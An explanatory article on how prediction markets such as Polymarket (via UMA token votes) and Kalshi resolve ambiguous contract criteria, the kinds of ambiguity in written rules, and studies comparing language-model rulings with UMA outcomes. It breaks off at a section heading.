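# AI models as judges of ambiguous criteria, and when a human should break the tie

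## What resolving a question involves and who does it now

A prediction market lets people trade contracts about future events. A contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so traders who pay 63 cents for one estimate the event's chance at roughly 63%. Forecasting tournaments work similarly but use points instead of money. Both depend on a resolution criterion, the written rule that determines whether a question resolves "yes" or "no". Once the event is over, a resolver applies that rule. The resolver can be a person, a company department, a crowd of voters or a piece of software. Most resolvers have been people or simple programs that read a number from a data feed, but developers have begun to give the job to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

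Resolving a question is a different task from forecasting it. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis, distinguishes the two by how they are evaluated. A forecaster gives probabilities and is judged on calibration, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen, and one miss proves little. A resolver decides whether an event happened, under the rule as written. Kota places this closer to fact-checking, which involves finding documents that bear on a claim and deciding whether they support it. A model's record in forecasting contests is therefore weak evidence of how well it can resolve questions.

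### The four steps

One of Kota's sample questions is whether the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates before March 2025. A resolver who takes it up has four things to do:

1. Find the facts: what the Federal Reserve decided, and on what dates.
2. Read the rule: whether "raise" refers to the announcement or to the day the new rate takes effect, which source counts, and when exactly the period closes.
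3. Apply the rule to the facts.
4. Declare the result, or annul the question if it has no valid answer.

Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. For example, traders agreed on what Volodymyr Zelenskyy wore to a NATO summit in 2025 but disputed whether it was a suit.

Some questions leave almost nothing to do at the second and third steps. Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, offers contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down within a set period. It settles them with a price feed from Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains. The feed gives an average price at the start and another at the end, and the market resolves "up" if the second is equal to or higher than the first. The same prices therefore always produce the same result, and the procedure has no stage for disputes.

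### A dispute on Polymarket

Most other questions need judgment. Polymarket's international platform runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger on which small programs hold traders' money and pay it out. These programs cannot look up the news, so they need an oracle, a mechanism that reports the outcome. In Polymarket's early years, its own staff resolved disputes. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company began to outsource the task in early 2022, when it reached a settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Leaving decisions to a scattered group of outsiders helped its argument that it was an offshore platform not subject to US rules.

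The outsiders are the holders of a cryptocurrency token issued by UMA, a protocol whose oracle is "optimistic", meaning that it accepts an answer as true unless someone puts up money to contest it. The procedure starts when someone proposes the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Polymarket's documentation of November 2026 still describes this step as open to anyone, but UMA moved in August 2025 to accept proposals only from approved parties, as The Block reported in *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

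A two-hour challenge window follows. If nobody objects, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Anyone who objects must post a bond of the same size. The first objection only opens a second proposal with its own window, so one careless challenge need not delay a market for days. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the software linking Polymarket to UMA, the first contested proposal still goes to a vote eventually, but the market uses the outcome of the second proposal instead.

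A challenge to the second proposal sends the question to the token holders. People post evidence and arguments on Discord, a chat service, for 24 to 48 hours. Voting then takes about 48 hours, and each holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens held. Voters submit sealed choices and reveal them later. UMA fines those in the minority, which it says pushes voters towards the correct answer. Resolving a disputed market takes four to six days in total.

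0xkowloon's *Market Resolution* lists four answers that UMA can return, and Polymarket's *Resolution* gives their effects:

| Answer | Effect on the market |
|---|---|
| Yes | Each "yes" contract pays $1, each "no" contract nothing |
| No | Each "no" contract pays $1, each "yes" contract nothing |
| Unknown | Every contract pays $0.50 |
| Too early | No result yet; the question needs a new proposal |

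The winner of a dispute recovers their bond and takes half of the loser's. If each side posts $750, a successful challenger gains $375 and an unsuccessful one loses $750. Considering only the bonds, a challenge is worthwhile only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of winning, though a trader with a large position has other reasons to challenge.

"Unknown" is the closest Polymarket comes to annulling a question, but it pays 50 cents a share instead of refunding what each trader paid. Someone who bought "yes" at 90 cents loses 40 cents, and someone who bought "no" at 10 cents gains 40. Traders can therefore gain or lose money depending on whether a question is judged unanswerable.

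The vote normally settles the question. However, the software sets no limit on how long a question can stay open, so one that repeatedly comes back as "too early" could in theory stay open indefinitely. Polymarket also keeps some power over the result. While trading is under way, it may publish "additional context", which voters should take into account but which cannot change the question's fundamental intent. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that the company had on rare occasions overruled UMA, and OpenZeppelin describes how the new software lets a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator settle a market directly.

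That software belongs to a wider rebuild, Protocol V2, which Polymarket tentatively scheduled to start on 2 November 2026 for new markets. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), V2 includes an "OracleAggregator" that can draw results from UMA, Chainlink and other data sources. The rebuild does not appear to have changed how disputes run. OpenZeppelin found that the developers had deliberately kept the old sequence of proposal, challenge and single replacement. Polymarket's documentation from after the planned switch lists the same bond, window and vote, and according to its changelog from late November, settling a disputed market still depends on UMA's voting rounds.

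The reforms since August 2025 have mainly changed who may take part. Proposers must now be on an approved list, UMA's own team opens each request for an answer and sets the bond and the length of the window, and only an authorised party can close the request. The aggregator could in principle also take rulings from a language model, but the announcement didn't include one among its sources.

### Resolution by company staff

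Kalshi, the other large market, operates under CFTC regulation and resolves its own questions. According to Kota, an operations team checks outcomes against sources named in advance, such as government statistics, league results and regulators' announcements, and an internal committee decides the ambiguous cases. Rulings come quickly and traders know who is responsible for them, but they have to trust a single company that also runs the market.

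Kota also argues that staff cannot keep up with the thousands of simultaneous markets that decentralised platforms support. Recent trading figures make that objection look weaker. CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026) puts the sector's volume for the third quarter of 2026 at $194.1 billion, of which Kalshi had $141.9 billion. These figures do not refute Kota, because they measure volume rather than the number of markets, but they show that in-house resolution has not kept Kalshi small. Polymarket's separate American exchange, which had $17.3 billion, also uses company staff, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?*. Company employees therefore resolve the markets that account for at least four-fifths of the money traded. Polymarket's international platform, where UMA's token holders vote, accounted for less than 9%.

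### How a model resolver works

A language model on its own has no record of events after its training, so a model resolver combines it with a short chain of other software. Kota built this kind of resolver and ran it on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose answers were already known.

The program first sends the question to a search engine in a fixed form ("What is the result of this question", followed by the text) and collects up to ten documents. A date filter drops anything published more than a day after the market resolved, which limits the model to what a resolver could have read at the time. The program then assembles an evidence packet containing the details of the question, the search query and its time, and each document's title, address, date and most relevant passages. The model receives this packet with the resolution criterion and returns a ruling, its reasons, and a confidence score.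 The model generates this score itself, and it has not been checked against past errors unless the designers did so separately.

The search engine does most of the fact-finding, and the model reads and applies the rule. If the search misses the decisive document, the model may reason soundly and still reach a wrong answer. Kota therefore gave all the models under test the same packet, to compare their reasoning separately from their searching. The test covered only part of the last of the four steps, because the recorded outcomes were all "yes" or "no". A resolver for a live market would also need to be able to annul a question or report that it is too early to tell.

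In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked models to resolve disputed Polymarket questions under Polymarket's official rules. They let each model search the web itself but told it to use only information from before UMA's decision. They put every question to each model three times and took the majority answer.

UMA already has such a system, called OOTruthBot, which according to Kota costs about half a cent per ruling, and Chainlink's research arm has tested another. The low cost explains much of the interest, since the alternative is several days of debate and voting.

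Models also apply contested criteria outside these markets. In arbitration, where the parties to a contract have a private judge settle their dispute, a model can read the submissions and draft a decision. Some forecasting benchmarks, which score predictions against outcomes, use models to resolve questions in bulk. AI developers routinely have one model grade another's written answers against a marking scheme.

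### How many disputes, and how much money

Only a small share of contracts are disputed. A Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that 0.2% of the platform's contracts reach a UMA vote. Kota estimates that about 1.5% of UMA proposals are challenged. These figures are not directly comparable, because one counts contracts that reach a vote and the other counts proposals that are challenged. Of the 140,582 Polymarket events that Wen and colleagues could retrieve on 27 October 2025, 558 (0.4%) had at least one dispute. Sports made up 31.5% of the disputed events, politics 20.4% and cryptocurrency 16.7%.

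By May 2026, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had triggered disputes that year, already more than in all of 2025, according to figures The Wall Street Journal took from Betmoar, a trading terminal. Trading also grew quickly over the same period, so the count alone does not show that a given contract had become more likely to be disputed.

The disputed events that Wen and colleagues found had drawn $972 million in trading, equivalent to about 3% of the more than $33 billion that Polymarket handled in 2025. The ratio is rough because the two figures cover different periods, but it suggests that disputes tend to occur in the bigger markets. The question about Zelenskyy's suit alone accounted for over $200 million.

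Three disputes from 2026 involved large sums. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported more than $170 million in bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran in April. In June, a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin went to a vote after more than $60 million in trading, according to The Defiant (2026). The same month, Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) described a single disputed market worth more than a third of the total that Wen and colleagues had counted eight months earlier.

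Trading volume overstates how much money depends on a ruling, because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it. The ruling determines who gets the dollar on each contract still open at the end.

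## The kinds of ambiguity in a written criterion

In most of the disputes described so far, traders agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether it met the criterion. A criterion can be ambiguous in at least seven ways, and rereading the rule carefully resolves only some of them.

One way to identify the kind of ambiguity behind a disagreement is to imagine changing one detail of the case and ask whether the disagreement would disappear. Many disputes contain more than one kind, so a case may need several of these checks.

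### A word with two senses

Some words have two distinct meanings, and an event can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Replacing the word with each meaning in turn tests for this kind of ambiguity. If readers agree on the answer under each meaning, they disagree only about which meaning the author intended.

On 3 January 2026 the United States bombed Venezuela, and its special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket had a $10.5 million market on whether the US would invade the country, and many traders thought the capture qualified, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*. In everyday speech, an armed raid that captures a president could easily count as an invasion. The contract used a narrower definition, "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the market resolved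 "no".

The contract's definition shows which sense applies, but it leaves some room for argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that the US announced after the raid that it would "run the country", then later backed away from the claim. A trader could accept the definition and still argue that the US had intended to establish control. That argument is about how far "control" extends, which is a problem of vagueness.

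### A vague word

A vague word may have only one meaning, but that meaning has no sharp boundary. In borderline cases, competent readers who know all the facts still disagree. You can check for vagueness by arranging examples from a clear "no" to a clear "yes". If readers agree at both ends and disagree in the middle, the word is vague.

Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* documents a series of this sort in Zelenskyy's clothes. At one end is the black field jacket he wore to Pope Francis's funeral on 26 April 2025, which traders mostly agreed was not a suit. At the other is the traditional Western suit he wore for his televised address on 23 February 2022. The disputed outfit, a black jacket and trousers that he wore in Berlin on 28 May 2025 and again at the NATO summit on 24 June, falls between them. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the two pieces appeared to be made from the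 same fabric but had a less traditional shape. A well-known menswear commentator told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that "most people would not think of that as a suit", so both sides could cite him.

Polymarket's rule, reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, did not define a suit. It named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source, so the outcome depended on how the press described his clothes. This helped little, because "consensus" is vague too. Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* lists the BBC, the New York Post, Reuters and the Kyiv Post among the outlets that called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit. Polymarket still said on 1 July that no consensus had confirmed that he wore one.

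UMA's token holders voted on the suit three times, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results. In the disputes of 25 and 30 June, about 93% and 94% of the voting power backed the answer that he had not yet worn a suit. In the dispute of 4 July, 93% backed a final "no", and the market closed on 8 July after $242 million in trading. These majorities are weak evidence that the case was clear, because UMA fines voters in the minority. Anyone who expects the others to vote "no" therefore has a reason to do the same, and by July voters had two earlier results to follow.

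The Iran contract of June 2026 had a fuller definition and still produced a borderline case. It concerned whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal market* (2026), the agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* notes that temporary agreements did not qualify.

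In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. It declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" but committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. The memorandum had features of both a 60-day truce, which would clearly have failed the test, and a ratified peace treaty, which would clearly have passed it. Two days after the deadline, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like it, the US would go back to shooting. A later Polymarket contract, listed by the data site Struct, describes the memorandum as a step towards a "final deal" for the UN Security Council to endorse.

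UMA's voters chose "yes". Partway through the vote, more than 99% of the voting power supported that answer. Ynet reports trading of $177 million on the 15 June contract and $479 million across all the deadlines Polymarket offered.

### Sources that conflict

A criterion may name two sources of evidence without ranking them. If removing one source would make the answer obvious, the ambiguity comes from the conflict between them.

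Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 is the standard example. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* quotes the contract, which was to resolve "yes" if Maduro won. The contract's primary source was official information from Venezuela, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The electoral council declared Maduro the winner by about 51% to 44% over Edmundo González. GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reported that the opposition and several world leaders rejected that result, and that independent exit polls cast doubt on it. The Carter Center (2025), a US organisation that observed the vote at the council's invitation, did not get access to the detailed results, although the council had signed an agreement promising full access.

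Rekt's *Hedging Bets* reports that the price of a Maduro victory rose to 95% after the official announcement, but UMA resolved the market for González. The official source alone supported Maduro, while González had a case based on press reports alone, although Rekt maintains that the ruling contradicted global consensus too. In the market's rules, "primary" suggests that official information prevails, but "also suffice" suggests that either source is enough, in which case the rule could justify both answers. "Wins" is also ambiguous because it can mean getting the most votes or being officially declared the winner.

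Careful drafting can remove this kind of conflict. A later contract, also listed by Struct, on who would lead Venezuela at the end of 2026 puts official information from the UN-recognised government first. Information from the UN and press reports count only if that government does not clearly state who is head of state. A resolver who follows this order may still reach an answer that many people think is false, but knows which source to use.

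### An event and its proof on different dates

An event can happen within the period a prediction market contract covers, while the proof of it appears only after the deadline. One way to check whether timing is the cause of a dispute is to suppose the deadline were later and see whether anyone would still object. Traders could see the result in the dispute over the company Strategy, because Polymarket ran the same question with several deadlines.

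Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), Polymarket's contracts on the sale with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved "yes" without dispute, and only the 31 May contract went to a vote. Holders of "yes" argued that the date of the sale should decide the outcome. Polymarket told voters that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify", and the market resolved "no".

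Drafters can deal with this in advance. The suit market's rules, for example, required that the images be both taken and released during the period. In the Strategy case, Polymarket sent its notice to voters after the deadline.

Timing was also a problem in the Iran market, where Trump signed the memorandum on 17 June, two days after the deadline. Ynet describes the contract as requiring either an official signing or public announcements by both governments that they had signed. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, an English version of the same report, describes the second option more loosely, as "unequivocal public confirmation by both governments". Trump had written on 14 June that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the two countries had finalised it. These statements might satisfy CTech's version, but they are much weaker support for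 a "yes" under Ynet's, since the losing traders say the US never announced a signing before the deadline.

### Who counts as a party

Sometimes a criterion names a person or group, but someone connected to them acts instead. A dispute involves this kind of ambiguity if it would not exist had the named party acted directly.

In April 2026, Polymarket traders could bet on a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. One trader, Garrick Wilhelm, put $567 on "no" because he thought Hezbollah would never agree to one. Israel then reached a truce with Lebanon's government. Some traders argued that this counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah, and 87% of UMA's voting tokens were cast in their favor, so Wilhelm lost his bet, The Wall Street Journal reported.

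On Wilhelm's reading, Hezbollah had to agree to the truce, while on the winning reading the truce only had to cover Hezbollah's fighting. Evidence that Hezbollah had authorised the government to negotiate on its behalf, for example, would have satisfied both readings. Without such evidence, a resolver has to decide whether the criterion requires Hezbollah's agreement.

### Letter against purpose

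The words of a criterion can give a clear answer that conflicts with what people wanted to find out. One way to check for this is to ask readers what the words require and, separately, what the criterion was meant to find out. If readers largely agree on each question but the two answers lead to different rulings, the conflict is between the criterion's wording and its purpose.

Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in Ukraine. The rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's map changed a few hours before resolution to falsely show the town in Russian hands. Polymarket resolved the market "yes", and the supposed advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the update "unapproved" and dismissed a staff member. The ruling followed the map, but a trader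 trying to predict the war would have wanted to know who held the town.

Conflicts like this also arise without any wrongdoing. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. The outcome depended on when the Office of Personnel Management's website showed the shutdown as over. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update its site until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. Kalshi made a similar choice in a contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience. Its rules called for resolution once a major news source published viewing figures. The New York Times published preliminary figures without labelling them as such and reported higher ones the next day, but Kalshi kept the first set.

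A government shutdown could "end" when Congress passes a bill, when the president signs it or when offices reopen. A criterion can remove that vagueness by naming a website or newspaper whose report decides the question, but the resolver must then follow that source even when it is late or wrong. Removing vague words this way therefore makes conflicts between a criterion's wording and its purpose more likely.

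### Gaps

A gap is a situation that a criterion's writers did not foresee and that its wording does not cover. When two sides disagree about a gap, neither can point to wording or an evident aim that favours its answer, as each usually can with the other kinds of ambiguity.

A common cause of ambiguity is a data source that stops publishing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics could not carry out its usual price survey during the government shutdown of October 2025 and did not publish an overall consumer price index for that month. Without a fallback clause, a resolver would have no basis for answering yes or no to a question on whether the October figure would show inflation above 3%.

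Many Polymarket contracts specify a default outcome. Under the suit market's rules, anything short of a "yes" meant "no", and the 2024 Venezuela contract was to resolve "no" if the result was still unknown at the end of the year. A default provides an answer when the criterion otherwise would not, but that answer can conflict with the criterion's purpose. With such a default, the inflation question would resolve "no" even if prices had risen by 4%.

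These two kinds can be hard to tell apart, as the Myrnohrad market shows. If the institute's map means whatever its website displays, the letter of the rule required a "yes". If it means only what the institute has approved, the rule may not have covered an unauthorised edit, which would make the case a gap.

### Why drafting cannot remove all of these

Even if drafters rank their sources, specify when proof must appear and add a fallback clause, some doubtful cases will remain. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in his 1958 essay "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals", using the example of a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones.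 In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of language "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot eliminate this kind of ambiguity. People who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The lawmakers in his example wanted to keep the park peaceful and had ordinary cars in mind. They never weighed that peace against a child's enjoyment of a motorised toy car. When a child arrives with one, somebody has to weigh the two for the first time, and studying the lawmakers' intentions would not help much because they had none on this point.

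Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart the same year with a different example. Suppose some citizens want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it seems odd to say that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller argued that readers need to consider a rule's purpose even when its words look clear. In his example the rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, which shows that defining "vehicle" more exactly would not have solved every problem.

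Longer definitions run into Hart's difficulty again, because the added words can also be disputed. Polymarket defined an invasion partly by "control" and a permanent deal partly by a "lasting end to hostilities", and traders could then dispute those phrases. The Astral Codex Ten post reports that Polymarket's staff are constantly working on clearer rules, but concludes that nobody can specify every possible state of the world in advance.

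### What would settle each kind

The kinds also differ in what a resolver needs in order to reach an answer.

| Kind | Change that would end the disagreement | What would settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| Word with two senses | Replace the word with one of its meanings | Closer reading, if a definition or the context shows the sense |
| Vague word | Move the facts to a clear case | A choice about where to draw the line |
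| Conflicting sources | Remove one source | Closer reading if the rule ranks them, otherwise a choice |
| Event and proof on different dates | Extend the deadline | Closer reading if the rule covers the date of proof, otherwise a choice |
| Who counts as a party | Have the named party act for itself | Facts about who authorised or accepted the act, then possibly a choice |
| Letter against purpose | Bring the named source into line with reality | A choice, unless the rules state which prevails |
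| Gap | Add the missing clause | A choice, or annulment |

More facts resolve ambiguity less often than one might expect. People disagreed about Zelenskyy's jacket and Strategy's sale even though everyone could look at photographs of the jacket and Strategy's own filing gave the dates of the sale. In Venezuela, the full vote counts would have helped a resolver who took "wins" to mean getting the most votes, but they would not have shown whether a consensus of reporting could override the official declaration.

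Closer reading works when the author settled the point somewhere in the text, as with the definition of "invasion". Otherwise the resolver, whether a person or a model, has to make a choice, although some choices may be easier to justify than others. Searching for more documents will not remove the need to choose.

### Whether anyone can spot ambiguity beforehand

If ambiguity were visible in the rules, a platform could find and repair risky contracts before anyone traded them. Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify such contracts. They paired 549 Polymarket markets that were later disputed with 549 randomly chosen markets that were not. For each market, the models were given only the rules and some timestamps. The prompt also included twelve worked examples, nine of them disputed, which covered problems such as unclear wording, missing evidence and inconsistent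 reports.

Guessing would have been right about half the time. In the table, precision is the share of flagged markets that ended in a dispute, and recall is the share of disputed markets that the model flagged.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 63% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54% | 57% | 34% |
| Qwen Max | 47% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 26% |

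Even the best model missed two-thirds of the disputes. It would do worse as a screening tool, because disputes are rare. Claude's rates imply that it flagged about 186 of the disputed markets and 109 of the undisputed ones. At the same rates, it would flag roughly 28,000 of the events in the study's full data, and fewer than one in a hundred of those flags would be correct.

Wen and colleagues attribute disputes mainly to outside developments, such as changing facts, conflicting reports and delays in official confirmation, and infer that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. The Strategy contracts lend this some support. The versions with deadlines in May, June and December had the same question, but only the May version led to a dispute. Nobody could have predicted from the rules which version would be disputed, because that depended on when the company sold and when it filed.

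The wording still mattered, however. A sentence in the May contract about the date of disclosure could have prevented the dispute, or at least given voters a clear answer. The word "suit" caused no trouble until Zelenskyy, who had been wearing field jackets, wore something between a field jacket and a suit. Both disputes required an unclear rule and an event that exposed it. A model that sees only the rules can at best identify the unclear rule.

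GPT-4o's score also complicates the inference. With 1,098 markets, a model that guessed at random would score between 47% and 53% about 95 times in 100. GPT-4o scored 40%, so reversing all its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the four models. The material given to the models must therefore have contained some information related to disputes, even though GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it. That information may have come from the subject or the dates instead of the wording. Important markets may attract both longer, more careful rules and more challenges, which would mislead a model that treats careful drafting as a sign that a dispute is unlikely. The study did not test this.

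The labels are also a problem, because a dispute is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. A challenge requires a bond, so traders may leave an unclear market alone if little money depends on it. Traders can also dispute a market whose rules are reasonably clear. In March 2025 a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved "yes" even though the two countries had no official agreement, according to Craig, a DL News correspondent. Astral Codex Ten blames a group of "yes" holders who pushed for a vote when few people were paying attention. Polymarket intervened for "no" with two minutes left, then switched to "yes" when it saw which way the vote was going. A reader could have predicted little of this from the wording of the rules.

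A better test of the inference would compare markets of similar size on similar subjects and have people rate how clear the rules are without knowing which markets ended in a dispute. It would also use newer models, since all four date from 2024 or 2025.

Predicting a dispute is harder than finding a defect, because a reader can check whether a contract ranks its sources, covers late proof and has a fallback clause without knowing anything about the future. Astral Codex Ten mentions a proposal to have language models write the rules, since they will list more edge cases than a person would have the patience to write. Wen and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no forecast, so their results have little bearing on how well models would write rules.

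Vague words need attention for as long as a market is open, because a difficult case may arise only after the rule is written. After Zelenskyy appeared in Berlin in his black jacket, Polymarket had almost four weeks before the NATO summit to announce whether that outfit would count. The company routinely issues such clarifications to prevent disputes, according to The Wall Street Journal.

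## What makes a ruling on an ambiguous case correct

People can mean at least four things when they call a ruling correct: that it matches the facts, that it matches what the parties intended, that it matches how ordinary readers understand the words, or that it came from the body with authority to rule. In clear cases, all four standards support the same ruling, so nobody needs to say which one they mean. In ambiguous cases, a resolver that looks accurate by one standard may look inaccurate by another.

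### Four standards applied to one dispute

The dispute over Strategy's bitcoin, which the company sold in May 2026 but disclosed a day after the contract's deadline, shows how this happens.

| Standard | A correct ruling matches | Answer in the Strategy case |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What happened | Yes, the company sold before the deadline |
| Parties' intention | What the people who wrote and traded the contract meant | Unclear |
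| Ordinary readers | What most competent readers would take the words to mean | Probably yes |
| Authorised body | What UMA's token holders decided | No |

Someone has to decide what the contract required before the facts can settle the case. A sale in May is enough if only the sale date counts, but not if proof also had to arrive by the deadline. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), the rules explicitly referred to when the sale occurs, not when the company announces it.

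Intention is harder to establish, because Polymarket wrote the contract and thousands of strangers traded it. *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* (Frances, 2026) reports that Polymarket explained its view only in a note it added after the conflict arose. Several traders called this moving the goalposts, since most of the $80 million in trading had already taken place. The note shows what Polymarket wanted in June, but it is weaker evidence of what Polymarket meant when it wrote the rules. There may have been no intention to find, if nobody had thought about late disclosure.

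Judges in English and American contract law partly avoid this problem by looking mostly for what a reasonable person would have understood from the words, not for what each party privately thought. That brings intention close to the ordinary reader's view. The table's entry for ordinary readers is "probably" because nobody appears to have surveyed people with no money at stake. Ordinary usage is a poor guide where a contract defines its own terms, as Polymarket's Venezuela contract did with "invasion".

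The authorised body's ruling decides who gets paid, but it can be final without being correct. Hart made this point in *The Concept of Law* by comparing two games. In the first, a scorer applies a scoring rule and nobody can appeal. Players can still say the scorer made a mistake, even though the score stands. In the second, the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. Polymarket resembles the first game, because it publishes criteria for voters to apply. If UMA's vote were correct by definition, a price of 63 cents would estimate the chance that voters will say "yes", not the chance that the event will happen.

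### Five models compared with UMA's results

Wen and colleagues measured models against the authorised body's decisions. They kept the 259 disputed Polymarket events in their data whose records showed a final resolution, then compared that resolution with the majority answer from three runs of each of five models.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.58%) | 87.64% |
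| Qwen Max | 231 (89.19%) | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.03%) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.38%) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 (71.43%) | 86.10% |

The top three are effectively tied. Only four markets separate them, and with a sample of 259 the margin of error is nearly four percentage points either way. The two OpenAI models are clearly behind, and both were already old at the time of the test.

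GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer in all three runs in 86.10% of markets, yet it agreed with UMA least often. GPT-4o changed its answer much more often but agreed with UMA more. In almost all the markets where a model's answers varied, two of the three runs matched. GPT-4o gave three different answers in four markets and the search version did so in one, so some runs must have produced an answer other than "yes" or "no".

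Wen and colleagues conclude that models could assist with disputes, but not that they should replace the voters. There are several reasons to treat even this conclusion with caution.

### What the agreement rate leaves open

UMA's result is a contested standard for whether a ruling is correct. The protocol fines voters in the minority, and some voters have bet on the disputes they vote on, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. DeepSeek could therefore have been right in some of the 27 markets where it disagreed with UMA, and wrong in some of those where it agreed.

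Some of the results may not have come from a vote. Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical record. A first dispute only opens a second proposal, so a market with this record could have resolved without a vote by token holders. In that case, a model that matches the result has agreed with a second proposal that nobody disputed.

The study also omits how many of the 259 markets resolved "yes" and how many "no". Many Polymarket contracts resolve "no" by default, so the split may well be uneven. If 80% had resolved "no", a program that always answered "no" would have scored 80% and beaten both OpenAI models. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

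kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

DeepSeek's 89.58% agreement with UMA could be strong or only moderate after correcting for chance, depending on how often each answered "no". Kappa makes this correction, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If DeepSeek and UMA each answered "no" in the same share of markets, kappa would be 0.79 for a share of 50%, 0.67 for 80% and 0.42 for 90%.

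The models may also have used information from after UMA's decision. The researchers told them to search only for earlier material, but an instruction is weaker than a filter like Kota's, and a model that found an article about the outcome could have repeated it. Even earlier material can reveal the answer, because traders' prices often show how they expect a vote to go, and a model that follows those prices is predicting the vote instead of interpreting the rule.

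Finally, a market can be disputed without being ambiguous. For example, someone may propose an answer before the event is over, and another trader may object for that reason alone. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) gives some idea of the mix of disputes. It covers 529,408 markets, of which 1,634 (0.31%) were disputed. Only 0.15% of the 212,163 markets that relied on a sports official were disputed, but they accounted for roughly a fifth of all disputes. An official result usually leaves little to interpret, although the contract may not cover a postponed match.

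In the same data, wording and disputes are related. The dispute rate was 0.66% where the contract gave only a description and 1.01% where it had no identifiable source. A simple statistical model, given the contract's text at launch, ranked a random disputed market as riskier than a random undisputed one 78% of the time. That counts against Wen and colleagues' view that the clarity of the rules is not decisive, although the model may have relied partly on what the text reveals about the subject. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty went with 23% higher odds of a dispute. The researchers suspect that contract writers add clauses when they expect trouble.

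When a sample mixes clear and ambiguous markets, good results on the clear ones can hide poor performance on the ambiguous ones. Suppose 200 of the 259 markets were clear and DeepSeek got all of them right. It would then have matched UMA in 32 of the other 59, or 54%, which is about as good as tossing a coin. The published figures are compatible with that result, but also with much better performance on the ambiguous markets. To find out how well DeepSeek did on those, researchers would need to have readers with no stake in the markets identify the ambiguous ones, then report agreement on them separately.

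### Ambiguity collapse

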